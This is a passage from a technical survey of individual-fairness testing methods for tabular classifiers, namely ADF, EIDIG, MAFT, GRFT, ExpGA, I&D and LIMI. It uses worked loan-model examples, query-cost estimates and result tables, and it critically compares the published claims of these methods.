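| Untuned hyperparameters | 15 of 36 |
| Selection bias | 22 of 36 |
| Label bias | 23 of 36 |

Du and Chen attribute the pattern to how easy the input space is to search. With biased data, neighbouring inputs had more similar coverage scores, and those scores were a better guide to the best inputs. With untuned hyperparameters, the scores were a weaker guide. Biased data may also raise a tester's hit rate simply by producing models that discriminate more.

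The order of the testers changed too. On the German credit data under ideal conditions, EIDIG had the best average rank for hit rate, at 2.2, against 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for AEQUITAS (lower is better). With label bias, EIDIG fell to last at 2.8, and the other two tied at 2.2. Even among the ten settings for a single condition, hit rates differed significantly in all 180 of Du and Chen's comparisons.

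## Gradients as local guidance in ADF, EIDIG and MAFT

ADF, EIDIG and MAFT use the model's gradient to choose which attributes to change. ADF and EIDIG are white-box methods because they need access to a neural network's internals to compute the gradient. MAFT follows nearly the same procedure but estimates the gradient from the model's scores. Comparing the three shows how much a tester loses without that access.

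### What a gradient adds to a yes or no

A smoothed version of the loan model returns a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(income + savings + 3 × gender − 11.5))

It grants a loan if the score is at least 0.5, which gives the same decisions as before. An applicant of gender 1 with income 5 and savings 4 scores 0.62. One more point of income raises the score to 0.82 but leaves the decision unchanged.

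The gradient for this applicant is 0.24 for income, 0.24 for savings and 0.71 for gender. The sign of each value shows which way to move that attribute, and its size shows how much the attribute matters.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, so a program can work backwards from the output to calculate how steeply it changes with each input. The program multiplies the weights along each route to an input and adds the products. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an input reaches the output by two routes, and its slope is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. One backward pass, known as backpropagation, gives the slopes for all the inputs at once.

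### The two phases of ADF

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) first appeared in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020). Its global phase starts from training records and works as follows:

1. Run a pair check on the record. If it is discriminatory, save it and move on to the next record.
2. Otherwise, among the versions of this person with other protected values, pick the one whose output differs most from the original.
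3. Compute the gradient for both members of the pair.
4. Find the unprotected attributes whose slopes have the same sign for both members. Move each of these by 1 in the direction that makes the network less confident in its current decision.
5. Put any value that has left its valid range back inside it, and return to step 1. Give up after ten rounds.

The loan model refuses an applicant with income 3 and savings 3, whatever their gender. The slopes for income and savings are both positive, so ADF raises both values to 4, where the model still refuses both genders, and then to 5, where only gender 1 gets the loan.

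ADF uses both members of a pair because pushing only one towards the decision boundary may also carry the other across. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on text, using both members found 22 percent more discriminatory texts than one standard single-input attack and 18 percent more than another.

The local phase has the opposite aim. It starts from a discriminatory pair and tries to keep both outputs where they are, so it favours attributes with small slopes. If g and g′ are the gradients of the two members, the chance of picking attribute i is proportional to

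1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|)

ADF then raises or lowers the selected attribute by 1, with equal probability. In Zhang and colleagues' example from the census data, weekly working hours have a 61 percent chance of being selected. Lowering them from 41 to 40 gives a new discriminatory instance.

The local phase thus uses the gradient to choose an attribute but not a direction. In the loan model, income and savings have equal slopes, so ADF's choices would be no better than random ones. The gradient helps when the slopes differ. Suppose gender is worth four points, income one and savings two. By the formula in the section on AEQUITAS, a step on income succeeds 75 percent of the time and a step on savings 50 percent. Choosing evenly between them would succeed 62.5 percent of the time. ADF would pick income two times in three and succeed 66.7 percent of the time.

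The gain is larger if the model almost ignores some attributes, but the results are then less varied. With the probabilities in the census example, about 600 of 1,000 local steps would change only working hours.

### Momentum and fewer gradients in EIDIG

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases but reuses information from earlier steps. On average, EIDIG found 19 percent more discriminatory instances than the previous best method and was 2.2 times as fast. Retraining on its results reduced individual discrimination by 80 percent, with a limited loss of accuracy.

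In the global phase, EIDIG adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

new total = 0.5 × old total + current gradient

A gradient therefore counts for half as much after one round and a quarter as much after two. If an attribute's slope is 0.4 in one round and −0.1 in the next, the total is 0.1, so the search keeps its direction. This helps it get past small dips in the output that would otherwise reverse it.

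In the local phase, EIDIG recomputes probabilities only after several steps, because a step of 1 seldom changes the gradient much. MAFT uses an interval of five steps. ADF takes the gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits a label. EIDIG saves part of the backward pass by taking the gradient of the output instead.

Researchers still use ADF and EIDIG to evaluate other methods. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) ran both, along with two other testers, to check how much discrimination remained in networks they had repaired.

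### Where ADF's lead comes from

Most of ADF's large lead over AEQUITAS came from having more seeds rather than from local guidance. Zhang and colleagues tested the two phases separately. In the global phase, which supplies the seeds, ADF found 7.6 times as many discriminatory instances as AEQUITAS. When both testers started from the same discriminatory seeds and took 1,000 local steps from each, ADF found 2.4 times as many (the geometric mean over six comparisons).

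Even the global figure may come more from extra attempts than from the gradient. AEQUITAS drew 1,000 random inputs, or 600 for the credit data. ADF started from the same number of records but had up to ten rounds to improve each one. The table estimates how many seeds AEQUITAS would find with up to ten random draws per start, if each draw had the hit rate it achieved with a single draw.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS, one draw per start | Up to ten random draws per start (calculated) | ADF |
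|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 655 | 658 |
| Census, race | 95 | 631 | 456 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 314 | 334 |
| Bank marketing, age | 43 | 356 | 872 |
| German credit, age | 175 | 581 | 594 |
| German credit, gender | 47 | 335 | 451 |

On this estimate, random draws would match or nearly match ADF in four of the six cases. ADF's gradient made a clear difference for the bank data and for gender in the credit data. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) later found that ADF and EIDIG gain more from extra seeds than from longer local searches.

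In 500 seconds, ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances as SG, but their average hit rates were almost equal, at 42.8 and 41.5 percent. ADF found more because it tested 6.6 times as many inputs. With the same seeds and number of local steps, ADF found 32 percent more instances than SG.

None of these tabular experiments includes a local search with no guidance at all. Zhang and colleagues did run one on text, using networks that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. The protected attributes were words for a country, ethnicity, race or religion, and each local step replaced another word with a similar one. Choosing the word at random gave a hit rate of 82.7 percent, and choosing it by gradient gave 91.7 percent. (Swapping "many" for "several" rarely changes a classifier's decision, so there was little room for improvement.)

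*NeuronFair* (2021) reports similar results for another white-box tester. The methods again differed much more in the global phase, where the tester found 9.45 times as many instances as AEQUITAS. In the local phase, it found 79 percent more than AEQUITAS, but the gradient-based methods were close to one another, with the tester finding 11 percent more than ADF and 3 percent more than EIDIG.

### Estimating the gradient in MAFT

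MAFT keeps EIDIG's procedure and replaces backpropagation with an estimate. If f is the model's score and x + h·eᵢ is the input x with attribute i raised by h, the estimated slope for attribute i is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

The error shrinks in proportion to h. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, the true slope is 4. The estimate is 4.001 with h = 0.001, and 5 with h = 1.

If h is too small, the difference in the score can be lost to rounding. *MAFT* tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. At 10⁻⁶ and below, the results were worse than ADF's. Above 10⁻⁵ they were stable, although the hit rate dropped at 10. *MAFT* recommends 1, the smallest step in the prepared tables. This also suits a real service, which might reject an input such as 4.001 dependants. However, the published estimator doesn't check the upper limit of each range, so it may still submit a value that is 1 too high.

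Estimating one gradient for an input with n attributes takes n + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each altered copy. MAFT estimates gradients for both members of a pair, which takes 2(n + 1) queries. Checking a pair on a protected attribute with two values takes two more. In the local phase, MAFT computes new gradients at most once every five steps, so it averages at most 2(n + 1)/5 + 2 queries per step.

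| Dataset | Attributes | Queries per global step | Queries per local step, on average | Queries per unguided step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 28 | 7.2 | 2 |
| German credit | 24 | 52 | 12 | 2 |
| Student performance | 32 | 68 | 15.2 | 2 |
| MEPS15 medical survey | 137 | 278 | 57.2 | 2 |

A program could skip a few of these because the pair check already provides the scores of the two originals, and the search never uses the slopes of the protected attributes.

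MAFT emphasises a version that sends all the altered copies to the model in one batch. This version needs only two calls to the model, however many attributes there are, which saves a lot of time on a graphics card. The model still processes the same number of inputs, so a service that charges per input would charge just as much.

For the census data, a guided local step uses 3.6 times as many queries as an unguided one, so it must succeed 3.6 times as often to find as many cases per query. If unguided steps succeed more than 28 percent of the time, even guided steps that always succeed will find fewer cases per query. The undirected version of AEQUITAS succeeded less often than that on five of the six models in its developers' experiments, so guidance could have improved the results there. The extra queries matter less when the pair check itself takes many queries, as it does for an attribute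 with many values, such as age.

### Trading income for savings

The gradient can also suggest changing two attributes together. Take the version of the loan model from the section on AEQUITAS in which gender is worth only one point. Every single step from a discriminatory profile fails there, because income and savings must add up to exactly 9. Smoothed in the same way, this model returns:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(income + savings + gender − 9.5))

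An applicant with income 5 and savings 4 scores 0.62 as gender 1 and 0.38 as gender 0.

With h = 1, the estimated slopes for income and savings are both 0.20 for gender 1 and both 0.24 for gender 0. Since the slopes are equal within each gender, raising income by 1 and lowering savings by 1 should leave both scores unchanged. The resulting profile, with income 6 and savings 3, is discriminatory. Repeating this change in both directions reaches all ten discriminatory profiles.

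MAFT's estimate contains the information needed for this move, but its local phase changes only one attribute at a time and resets the profile after a failed step, so it would find nothing new here.

The global phase changes several attributes at once, but it pushes them all towards the boundary. From income 3 and savings 3, it would move to 4 and 4, then 5 and 5, skipping the discriminatory profiles, where the two sum to 9. Income and savings always move together from this start, so their sum stays even. A search that raised one attribute while lowering another would avoid both problems without extra queries for the gradient.

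### MAFT against black-box and white-box testers

*MAFT* compares the testers on six-layer networks trained on seven datasets. Counting each protected attribute separately gives 14 test cases. In the main experiment, each tester had up to 1,000 starting inputs and 1,000 local steps per seed, and the results are averages over three runs. SG was too slow for that experiment, so its figures come from a smaller one with 100 of each.

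| Compared with | Access | Discriminatory instances found by MAFT | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | black-box | 14.7 times as many | 28% fewer |
| SG | black-box | 3.9 times as many | 32.6 times as many |
| ADF | white-box | 8% more | 71% more |
| EIDIG | white-box | 6% more | 16% fewer |

The MAFT abstract claims improvements of 14.69 times in effectiveness and 32.58 times in efficiency over existing black-box methods. The first figure is relative to AEQUITAS and the second to SG. AEQUITAS found discriminatory instances faster than MAFT, although its speed varied a lot, but it found few in total because it kept returning to inputs it had already tried.

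The claim that MAFT matches white-box methods is well supported for these networks. MAFT, ADF and EIDIG did not differ significantly in the number of instances, nor did MAFT and EIDIG in speed. Three runs might not reveal a small difference, but there is also direct evidence that the gradient estimates are good. The cosine similarity between estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, averaged above 0.8 on most of the test cases, with most values close to 1. The directions used in the global phase and the probabilities used in the local phase agreed about as well.

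Black-box access may still add overhead. The experiments measured time on a personal computer with a graphics card, where a batch of 13 inputs takes little longer than a single input. They did not compare the testers at an equal number of queries, which would matter more to someone testing a remote service.

### Where the estimate fails

If a model returns only labels, nearly all the estimated slopes are zero. MAFT suggests treating the label as a score of 0 or 1, but calls this a coarse solution. In the original loan model, an applicant of gender 0 whose income and savings add up to 11 gets an estimated slope of 1 for each attribute, because one more point changes the decision. At a sum of 9, the applicant of gender 1 is just as close to the boundary, but one more point changes nothing, so the slopes are zero. MAFT misses this boundary because it lies below the applicant's sum and MAFT only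 tries raising attributes.

Zero slopes also disrupt both phases. The global phase has no direction to follow, so the search does not move. In the local phase, the formula for the probabilities divides by zero, so a program needs another rule, such as choosing at random.

Decision trees cause a similar problem even when they return scores. A tree gives the same score to every input that reaches the same leaf, so the true gradient is zero inside each leaf. MAFT detects a change only if raising an attribute by h moves the input into a leaf with a different score. This will sometimes happen with h = 1, and an ensemble of many trees has more such boundaries, but a single shallow tree has large flat regions. *MAFT* states that the method should work for any model that is differentiable almost everywhere. A tree meets that condition, but its gradient gives no guidance. *MAFT* reports tests only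 on fully connected neural networks, so its claim that the method works for any algorithm remains untested.

Categorical attributes are a problem for all three testers. If occupations are coded as numbers, the estimated slope compares one occupation only with the next on the list. The local phase may then step down the list, to an occupation the estimate did not cover. True gradients are no better, because they describe tiny changes to a code that has meaning only at whole numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' census example, a global step lowers native country from 100, the code for a missing value. Since the valid codes end at 39, the program then assigns country 39. The new input is discriminatory, but the gradient provided no meaningful basis for choosing that country.

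### What access MAFT needs

*FairLint-DL*, from September 2026, and *Fairness Invariants* both list MAFT as a white-box method. *Fairness Invariants* does so on the grounds that MAFT requires knowledge of the classifier. The two papers share an author, so their judgements are not independent.

Contrary to this classification, MAFT is black-box as Du and Chen use the term, because it computes every gradient from the model's outputs and needs no weights, neurons or backward pass. Its published version takes its starting inputs from the training data, but an outside tester without those data could start from random inputs instead. Either way, the tester needs the model's scores, which many deployed systems don't return.

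## Genetic search for starting points in GRFT

GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing) focuses on finding many seeds, then searches around them at random. Quan and colleagues designed it after an experiment on how to divide testing effort between the global and local phases. It uses the model's scores but no true or estimated gradients.

### More seeds or longer searches

ADF, EIDIG and the white-box tester NeuronFair normally take 1,000 local steps from each seed. Quan and colleagues fixed the total at 100,000 local steps, varied the number of seeds and counted the discriminatory instances.

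| Seeds | Steps per seed | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 | 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 | 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 | 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Using five times as many seeds raised the totals by 56 to 61 percent, probably because a search around one seed gradually runs out of new instances. ADF found 55 instances per seed with 200 steps, 108 with 500 and 177 with 1,000. If the seeds in each run were equally good, the last 500 steps found about half as many instances per step as the first 200.

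The experiment does not count the effort of finding the seeds, which Quan and colleagues consider minimal. That is reasonable for an unfair model. On their census networks, ADF turned 429 of 1,000 training records into seeds, so finding 500 seeds would take about 1,200 records and at most 12,000 rounds of its global search. On a set of fairer models, however, ADF found only 63 seeds per 1,000 records. Finding 500 would take about 7,900 records and up to 79,000 rounds, almost as many as the local steps.

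### Earlier attempts at better seeds

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* introduced ExpGA, one of two methods from 2022 that had already tried to improve the starting points. For each training record, ExpGA uses LIME to rank the attributes by their influence on the model's decision, and it keeps the record if the protected attribute ranks high enough. The cut-off is chosen so that about a fifth of records pass. For the census data, it was about seventh out of 13, so the protected attribute did not need to have much influence.

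ExpGA then runs a genetic algorithm on these records. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one's fitness, and creates new candidates by combining and altering the fitter ones. The LIME ranking achieved little without this step. When the developers replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration from the same records, the hit rate never exceeded 6 percent, compared with an average of 49 percent for the full method.

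When ExpGA's developers tested it on neural networks, it found about four times as many discriminatory instances in an hour as ADF. In tests by Quan and colleagues, ExpGA found an average of 13,827 and ADF 140,958, and they attribute ExpGA's lower count to a shortage of good seeds. The two teams used different networks and stopping rules, but their results differ so much that neither ratio is a safe guide to other models.

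ExpGA's hit rates also don't count the queries that LIME makes. *ChiGA* (2026), a genetic tester that uses ExpGA as its baseline, avoids these queries by replacing LIME with a single chi-squared test, which measures how closely each attribute is associated with the model's outputs. When ChiGA alters a discriminatory profile, it favours the most influential attributes, whereas ADF favours the least influential ones because changing an influential attribute is more likely to end the discrimination.

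*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduces the other method, I&D. It changes the protected attribute in every training record, keeps the recorded outcome and trains a second model on the altered data. If the attribute is sex, the second model should treat women roughly as the original treats men, and vice versa. When the two models disagree about a record, I&D runs a pair check on it. To keep the seeds varied, it groups the confirmed discriminatory instances by how much each attribute contributed to the decision, then takes seeds from each group in turn.

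On average, 41.5 percent of 1,000 seeds chosen this way were discriminatory, compared with 11.2 percent for clustering and 4.1 percent for random selection. Ma, Tian and colleagues then gave these seeds to four existing testing tools, with a limit of 100 seeds and 100 local steps from each seed.

| Tester | Instances with its usual seeds | Instances with I&D's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | 123 | 3,225 |
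| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

ADF found 29 times as many instances as AEQUITAS when each used its usual seeds, but only 1.3 times as many when both used I&D's seeds. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that most of ADF's lead comes from its seeds. However, an outside tester could seldom use I&D, because it requires the training data with their outcomes and enough knowledge of the model to train a similar one.

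A later method starts from people whom the model treats fairly. In *Beyond the Seeds*, Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024) make the smallest changes to a person's profile that reverse the model's decision. The new profile lies close to the decision boundary, where changing a protected attribute is most likely to change the decision. They report finding about 13 times as many discriminatory instances as methods that rely on seeds.

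### How GRFT works

GRFT starts from 1,000 training records, drawn from four clusters. It works as follows:

1. Make a population of 100 profiles from one record by moving randomly chosen unprotected attributes up or down by as much as 5.
2. Run a pair check on every profile in the population. If any are discriminatory, save them all as seeds and move on to the next record.
3. Otherwise, work out the fitness of each profile.
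4. Keep the fittest profile and replace each of the others with a child of two parents. To choose a parent, draw three profiles at random from the fittest tenth and take the best of them.
5. Create the child by crossover, which mixes the parents' attribute values, and mutation, which moves three unprotected attributes by as much as 5. Both have a rate of 0.5.
6. Go back to step 2, and give up on the record after ten generations.
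7. Once the global phase is over, take 1,000 local steps from each seed. Each step raises or lowers one random unprotected attribute by 1. If the new profile is not discriminatory, return to the last one that was.

The fitness of an input x is

fitness(x) = Σ |f(x) − f(xₖ)|

where f is the model's score and the inputs xₖ are the same person with every other combination of protected values. A large difference suggests that a small change to the profile could put the two scores on opposite sides of the threshold. Fitness is only a rough guide, because scores of 0.95 and 0.55 differ a lot but lead to the same decision, while 0.51 and 0.49 hardly differ but lead to different ones.

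If the model returns only labels, every fair profile has a fitness of zero, so selection becomes random. The pair checks and the local search still work, and returning after each failure avoids the drift that weakens AEQUITAS.

### One generation on the loan model

The smoothed loan model from the previous section refuses an applicant with income 2 and savings 2, whatever their gender. Suppose GRFT makes a population of four instead of 100 from this record.

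| Profile | Income | Savings | Score, gender 0 | Score, gender 1 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.182 | 0.17 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.03 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

All the scores are below 0.5, so none of the profiles is discriminatory. B survives unchanged because it is the fittest. Suppose the first child inherits its income of 5 from A and its savings of 6 from B. Mutation lowers savings to 5, which gives scores of 0.18 for gender 0 and 0.82 for gender 1. The next round of pair checks finds this profile and saves it as a seed.

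Crossover moved the search several points at once by combining one parent's high income with the other's high savings. Combining their low values instead would have produced a child with income 1 and savings 1, further from the boundary than either parent. Such failures do little harm to the search because GRFT creates 99 children in each generation.

From the new seed, a local step might raise savings to 6, and the input would still be discriminatory. Another step up would bring the sum to 12, and both genders would get the loan, so the search would return to savings of 6 and try again.

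On an unfair model, GRFT may rarely use selection and crossover. If 4 percent of the altered profiles are discriminatory, a first population of 100 has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one, and if it does, GRFT stops there. On unrepaired networks, GRFT found an average of 3.8 seeds per starting record, about what such populations would produce without selection or crossover. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the first population would succeed only 10 percent of the time, so later generations would matter more. Quan and colleagues did not test a version without selection and crossover, so their results don't show how much these steps contribute.

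### Results on ordinary networks

Quan and colleagues trained six-layer networks on five datasets and tested 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. Each tester had 1,000 starting records, up to ten global rounds per record and 1,000 local steps per seed.

| Tester | Average instances found | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GRFT | 358,843 | 68 |
| EIDIG | 145,420 | 11,457 |
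| ADF | 140,958 | 40,573 |
| NeuronFair | 138,038 | 33,528 |
| ExpGA | 13,827 | 22,035 |
| LIMI (next section) | 11,849 | 1,560 |

The paper states that GRFT found the most instances for every dataset and combination of attributes, but its table contains two exceptions. For age in the bank data, GRFT found 138,389 instances, fewer than any of the three gradient-based testers, and EIDIG found the most with 257,761. All three also found more than GRFT for age and race together in the census data, where GRFT found 285,600 and EIDIG found 324,551. GRFT found the most in the other 14 cases, often by a wide margin.

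GRFT found more instances than EIDIG because it took many more local steps. It found an average of 3,848 seeds per dataset, compared with 434 for EIDIG, which can find at most one per starting record. At 1,000 steps per seed, GRFT took about 3.8 million local steps and EIDIG about 434,000. GRFT found eight new instances per 100 local steps, compared with 35 for EIDIG. Part of that difference is probably due to overlap, since many of GRFT's seeds are variants of the same record.

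In a comparison on the census data, GRFT found 72,729 discriminatory instances that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all missed, and only 259 that any of them also found. Running more than one tester could therefore produce a more varied collection of instances.

### Random or guided local steps

To separate the two phases, Quan and colleagues combined one tester's global search with another's local search. They used 1,000 census records, ten global rounds and 100 local steps per seed.

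| Global search | Local search | Instances | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.79 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 706 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,497 |
| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 29 |

With the same global search, EIDIG's guided local steps found 76 percent more instances than random steps, so local guidance helps when the number of steps is fixed. The gain in the local phase alone was probably larger, because the totals appear to include the seeds, which both versions share. GRFT averaged about 5,000 seeds on the census data in the main experiment. If the number was similar here, guidance more than doubled the number of instances found locally.

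Changing the global search had a larger effect. With random local steps, GRFT's seeds led to 5.6 times as many instances as EIDIG's. But this comparison did not fix the total number of steps, because each extra seed added another 100. In their first experiment, Quan and colleagues did fix the total, and five times as many seeds gave only about 60 percent more instances. For a fixed number of steps, local guidance therefore seems to matter about as much as having more seeds.

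GRFT found 7,317 instances a second with its own local search, which takes random steps, and 33 with EIDIG's, which uses gradients. The time spent computing gradients doesn't explain all of this gap. GRFT processes all its seeds in batches, while the gradient-based programs handle them separately. ExpGA uses no gradients and still took over 300 times as long as GRFT in the main experiment. A version of EIDIG that computed gradients for thousands of seeds at once should be much faster, although Quan and colleagues consider this difficult.

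### When queries are expensive

Speed matters less if the model is behind a paid or rate-limited service. GRFT's 3.8 million local steps require at least 7.7 million queries. A computer with a copy of the network can run them in about a minute, but a service that allows 100 queries a second would take 21 hours.

A black-box tester needs extra queries for local guidance. With the gradient estimates in *MAFT*, a guided step on the census data takes 3.6 times as many queries as a random one if the protected attribute has two values. In the experiment above, guidance found only about twice as many instances. Random steps are therefore the better choice for a two-valued attribute such as gender, even when the tester needs to limit queries.

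The balance shifts toward guided search when the protected attribute has more values, because estimating the gradient still adds only about 5.2 queries per step. With nine age bands, an unguided step takes up to nine queries and a guided one up to 14.2, or 58 percent more. That increase is smaller than the gain from guidance. The break-even point is between five and seven values, if estimated gradients guide the search as well as true ones. It is higher for tables with more columns, where estimating a gradient takes more queries.

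Quan and colleagues did not compare testers at an equal number of queries. Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) made that comparison in *Cobweb* for a newer genetic tester, which spreads its first population across the input space and rewards profiles in regions it has not yet explored. With fixed query budgets on seven datasets, the tester was on average about 1.6 times as effective as earlier methods and 2.9 times as efficient.

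### Tests on repaired models

Developers would normally try to repair an unfair model before releasing it, so Quan and colleagues also tested repaired networks. The simplest repair, flip-augmented training, adds a copy of each training record with the protected attribute changed and the outcome unchanged. Another repair retrains the network on discriminatory instances that EIDIG has found. Faire and CARE adjust the neurons responsible for discrimination, and RULER uses adversarial training.

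The GRFT paper also proposes its own repair method. It adds the fitness of each training record to the loss, so the network learns to give similar scores to people who differ only in protected attributes.

| Repair | Instances found by GRFT | Instances found by the best gradient-based tester | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305,820 | 150,672 | 80.4% |
| Retraining on discriminatory instances | 147,134 | 46,161 | 79.9% |
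| Faire | 278,344 | 90,542 | 77.5% |
| CARE | 196,784 | 85,937 | 79.5% |
| RULER | 196,444 | 68,528 | 79.0% |
| Flip-augmented training | 7,217 | 2,011 | 79.1% |
| GRFT's repair | 2,851 | 517 | 79.8% |

(These are averages over the five datasets, so the first row differs from the average over 16 combinations given earlier.)

Flip-augmented training reduced the number of instances GRFT found by 98 percent, while retraining on discriminatory instances reduced it by 52 percent. Flipping doesn't require a tester, which weakens the case for collecting large numbers of instances just to retrain on them.

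A sixth repair, multitask learning, trains the network to hide the protected attribute from a second classifier. On the credit and COMPAS data, the repaired networks gave everyone the same answer, so no tester could find discrimination. On the other three datasets, GRFT found an average of 575,645 discriminatory instances, up from 386,987 before the repair.

GRFT found the most discriminatory instances in 21 of the 28 combinations of repair and dataset where there was discrimination to find. Four of its seven losses were on the bank data. On a supplementary web page, *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, GRFT's developers claim a lead only for "most combinations".

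GRFT came first on all five datasets after flip-augmented training, where seeds were scarce. On the census data, it found 1,439 seeds, compared with 109 for the best gradient-based tester. Each seed also led to far fewer new instances than before. On the original census networks, 1,000 local steps from a seed produced an average of 93 new instances for GRFT and 368 for EIDIG. After flip-augmented training, the averages fell to about four for GRFT and six for EIDIG. This fits the earlier reasoning that a fairer model has narrower discriminatory bands, so even a single step is likely to leave them. On such models, guiding the local search can do little to improve results, and most of the difference between testers comes from finding more seeds.

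Quan and colleagues also compressed the repaired networks by storing their weights less precisely, as developers often do for phones. They conclude that this generally makes discrimination worse, but the evidence is mixed. Full compression of the flip-trained network raised GRFT's count for age from 16,572 to 62,142 in the credit data, but lowered it slightly in the census data, from 5,808 to 5,685.

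### A separate test of the repairs

Ma, Xuan and colleagues found much smaller benefits from the same repairs. In their tests with GRFT, the number of discriminatory instances fell to 64 percent of the original after flipping and 50 percent after GRFT's repair, compared with 2 percent and 1 percent in Quan and colleagues' experiments. GRFT's repair also reduced accuracy more, by an average of 3.3 percentage points instead of 0.6. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Ma, Xuan and colleagues gave the methods 100 records to repair and at most 500 others to preserve accuracy, while Quan and colleagues used the full training data.

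Their own method, ProF, left 16 percent. It calculates limits on the network's output for all versions of a person at once, then adjusts the weights until every version is guaranteed to get the same decision. This guarantee covers only the 100 people in the repair set, and the method needs access to the weights.

In some of their results, a search also found more instances after discrimination had become rarer. For gender in the German credit data, flipping reduced the share of discriminatory inputs in a uniform random sample from 7.43 to 2.99 percent, yet GRFT found 1.4 times as many instances as before the repair and NeuronFair found 5.8 times as many. Ma, Xuan and colleagues take such results as a sign that the testers reveal defects more precisely than uniform sampling does. But a search can return more instances from a fairer model simply because it happens to find more seeds.

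## Realistic test cases in LIMI and in causal perturbation

The testers described so far treat any combination of valid values as a possible person, but many of these people could not exist. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 10-year-old who gets a loan. The pair check can create more impossible people, such as a female husband. LIMI, the paper's tester, starts from realistic profiles but leaves the pair check unchanged. TabChange, from June 2026, offers a replacement for the plain flip in that check.

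### Do impossible people matter?

A model learns from records of real people, so it has little basis for a decision about a 10-year-old borrower. If a developer retrains the model on thousands of such unrealistic cases, it may become fairer on those cases but still discriminate against actual applicants. A discrimination rate measured on such cases may also be wrong for real people.

One reply is that a model should not discriminate on any input it accepts. Rules about who is plausible can also exclude real people, so Du and Chen assume no restrictions on how the protected attribute combines with the others. Their example is very talented students who finish university at a very young age. A tester that rejected such profiles would never check how the model treats these students. Existing records also leave out people who may apply later.

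Whether test inputs need to be realistic depends on the purpose of the test. One pair of valid inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and get different answers proves that the model uses that attribute, even if no such person could exist. Estimating how many people the model affects, or repairing it, requires realistic inputs. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, apply the second point to a regulator who examines a bank's loan software. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, but only those who apply matter, so the regulator can check a large sample of them.

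Xiao and colleagues measured how much the choice of inputs changes the result by running pair checks on six-layer neural networks, using both random inputs and the records in each dataset. The table gives the share of each type of input that was discriminatory for six of their combinations, including one from MEPS, a medical survey.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Random inputs | Real records |
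|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Adult, age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| German credit, gender | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German credit, age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| MEPS, gender | 7.8% | 11.7% |

Unrealistic inputs can make a model look fairer than it is. In every row, random inputs understated the rate for real people, although the difference was negligible for the credit data. For race and age in the Adult data, random inputs gave less than half the rate for real people.

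### How LIMI works

LIMI relies on a generator, a program that produces records resembling real ones. Xiao and colleagues use CTGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) designed for tables. A GAN has two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these records from real ones. After successful training, the generator turns most latent vectors into records of plausible people, and similar vectors into records of similar people. Training took 13 minutes per table on average.

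LIMI then works as follows:

1. Draw a million latent vectors, turn each into a record and run the model under test on it.
2. Keep the vectors for which the model gives its decision a score above 0.7. Resample them to get 50,000 approvals and 50,000 refusals.
3. Fit a linear boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the two groups of latent vectors z. This boundary is the surrogate.
4. Move each of the original million vectors straight onto the boundary: z₀ = z − (w·z + b) × w / |w|².
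5. Add two candidates at a distance of 0.3 on either side of z₀.
6. Turn the three candidates into records and run a pair check on each, stopping at the first discriminatory one.

Step 2 uses the model's scores, but the other steps need only labels. The procedure has no local phase, since every candidate comes from a fresh random vector.

The loan model shows what the extra candidates are for. Suppose that income and savings tend to rise together in the training data, and that the generator has learned

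income = 5 + 2z₁ + z₂ and savings = 5 + 2z₁ − z₂,

rounded to whole numbers. The vector (−1, 1) produces income 4 and savings 2, and the model refuses this applicant as either gender. If the surrogate boundary is at z₁ = 0.5, LIMI moves the vector to (0.5, 1), which gives income 7 and savings 5. Both genders now get the loan, so the boundary is slightly too high. The candidate at z₁ = 0.8 fails for the same reason, but the one at z₁ = 0.2 gives income 6 and savings 4, and only gender 1 gets the loan. The applicant has become richer in a way that fits the data, with income still two points above savings.

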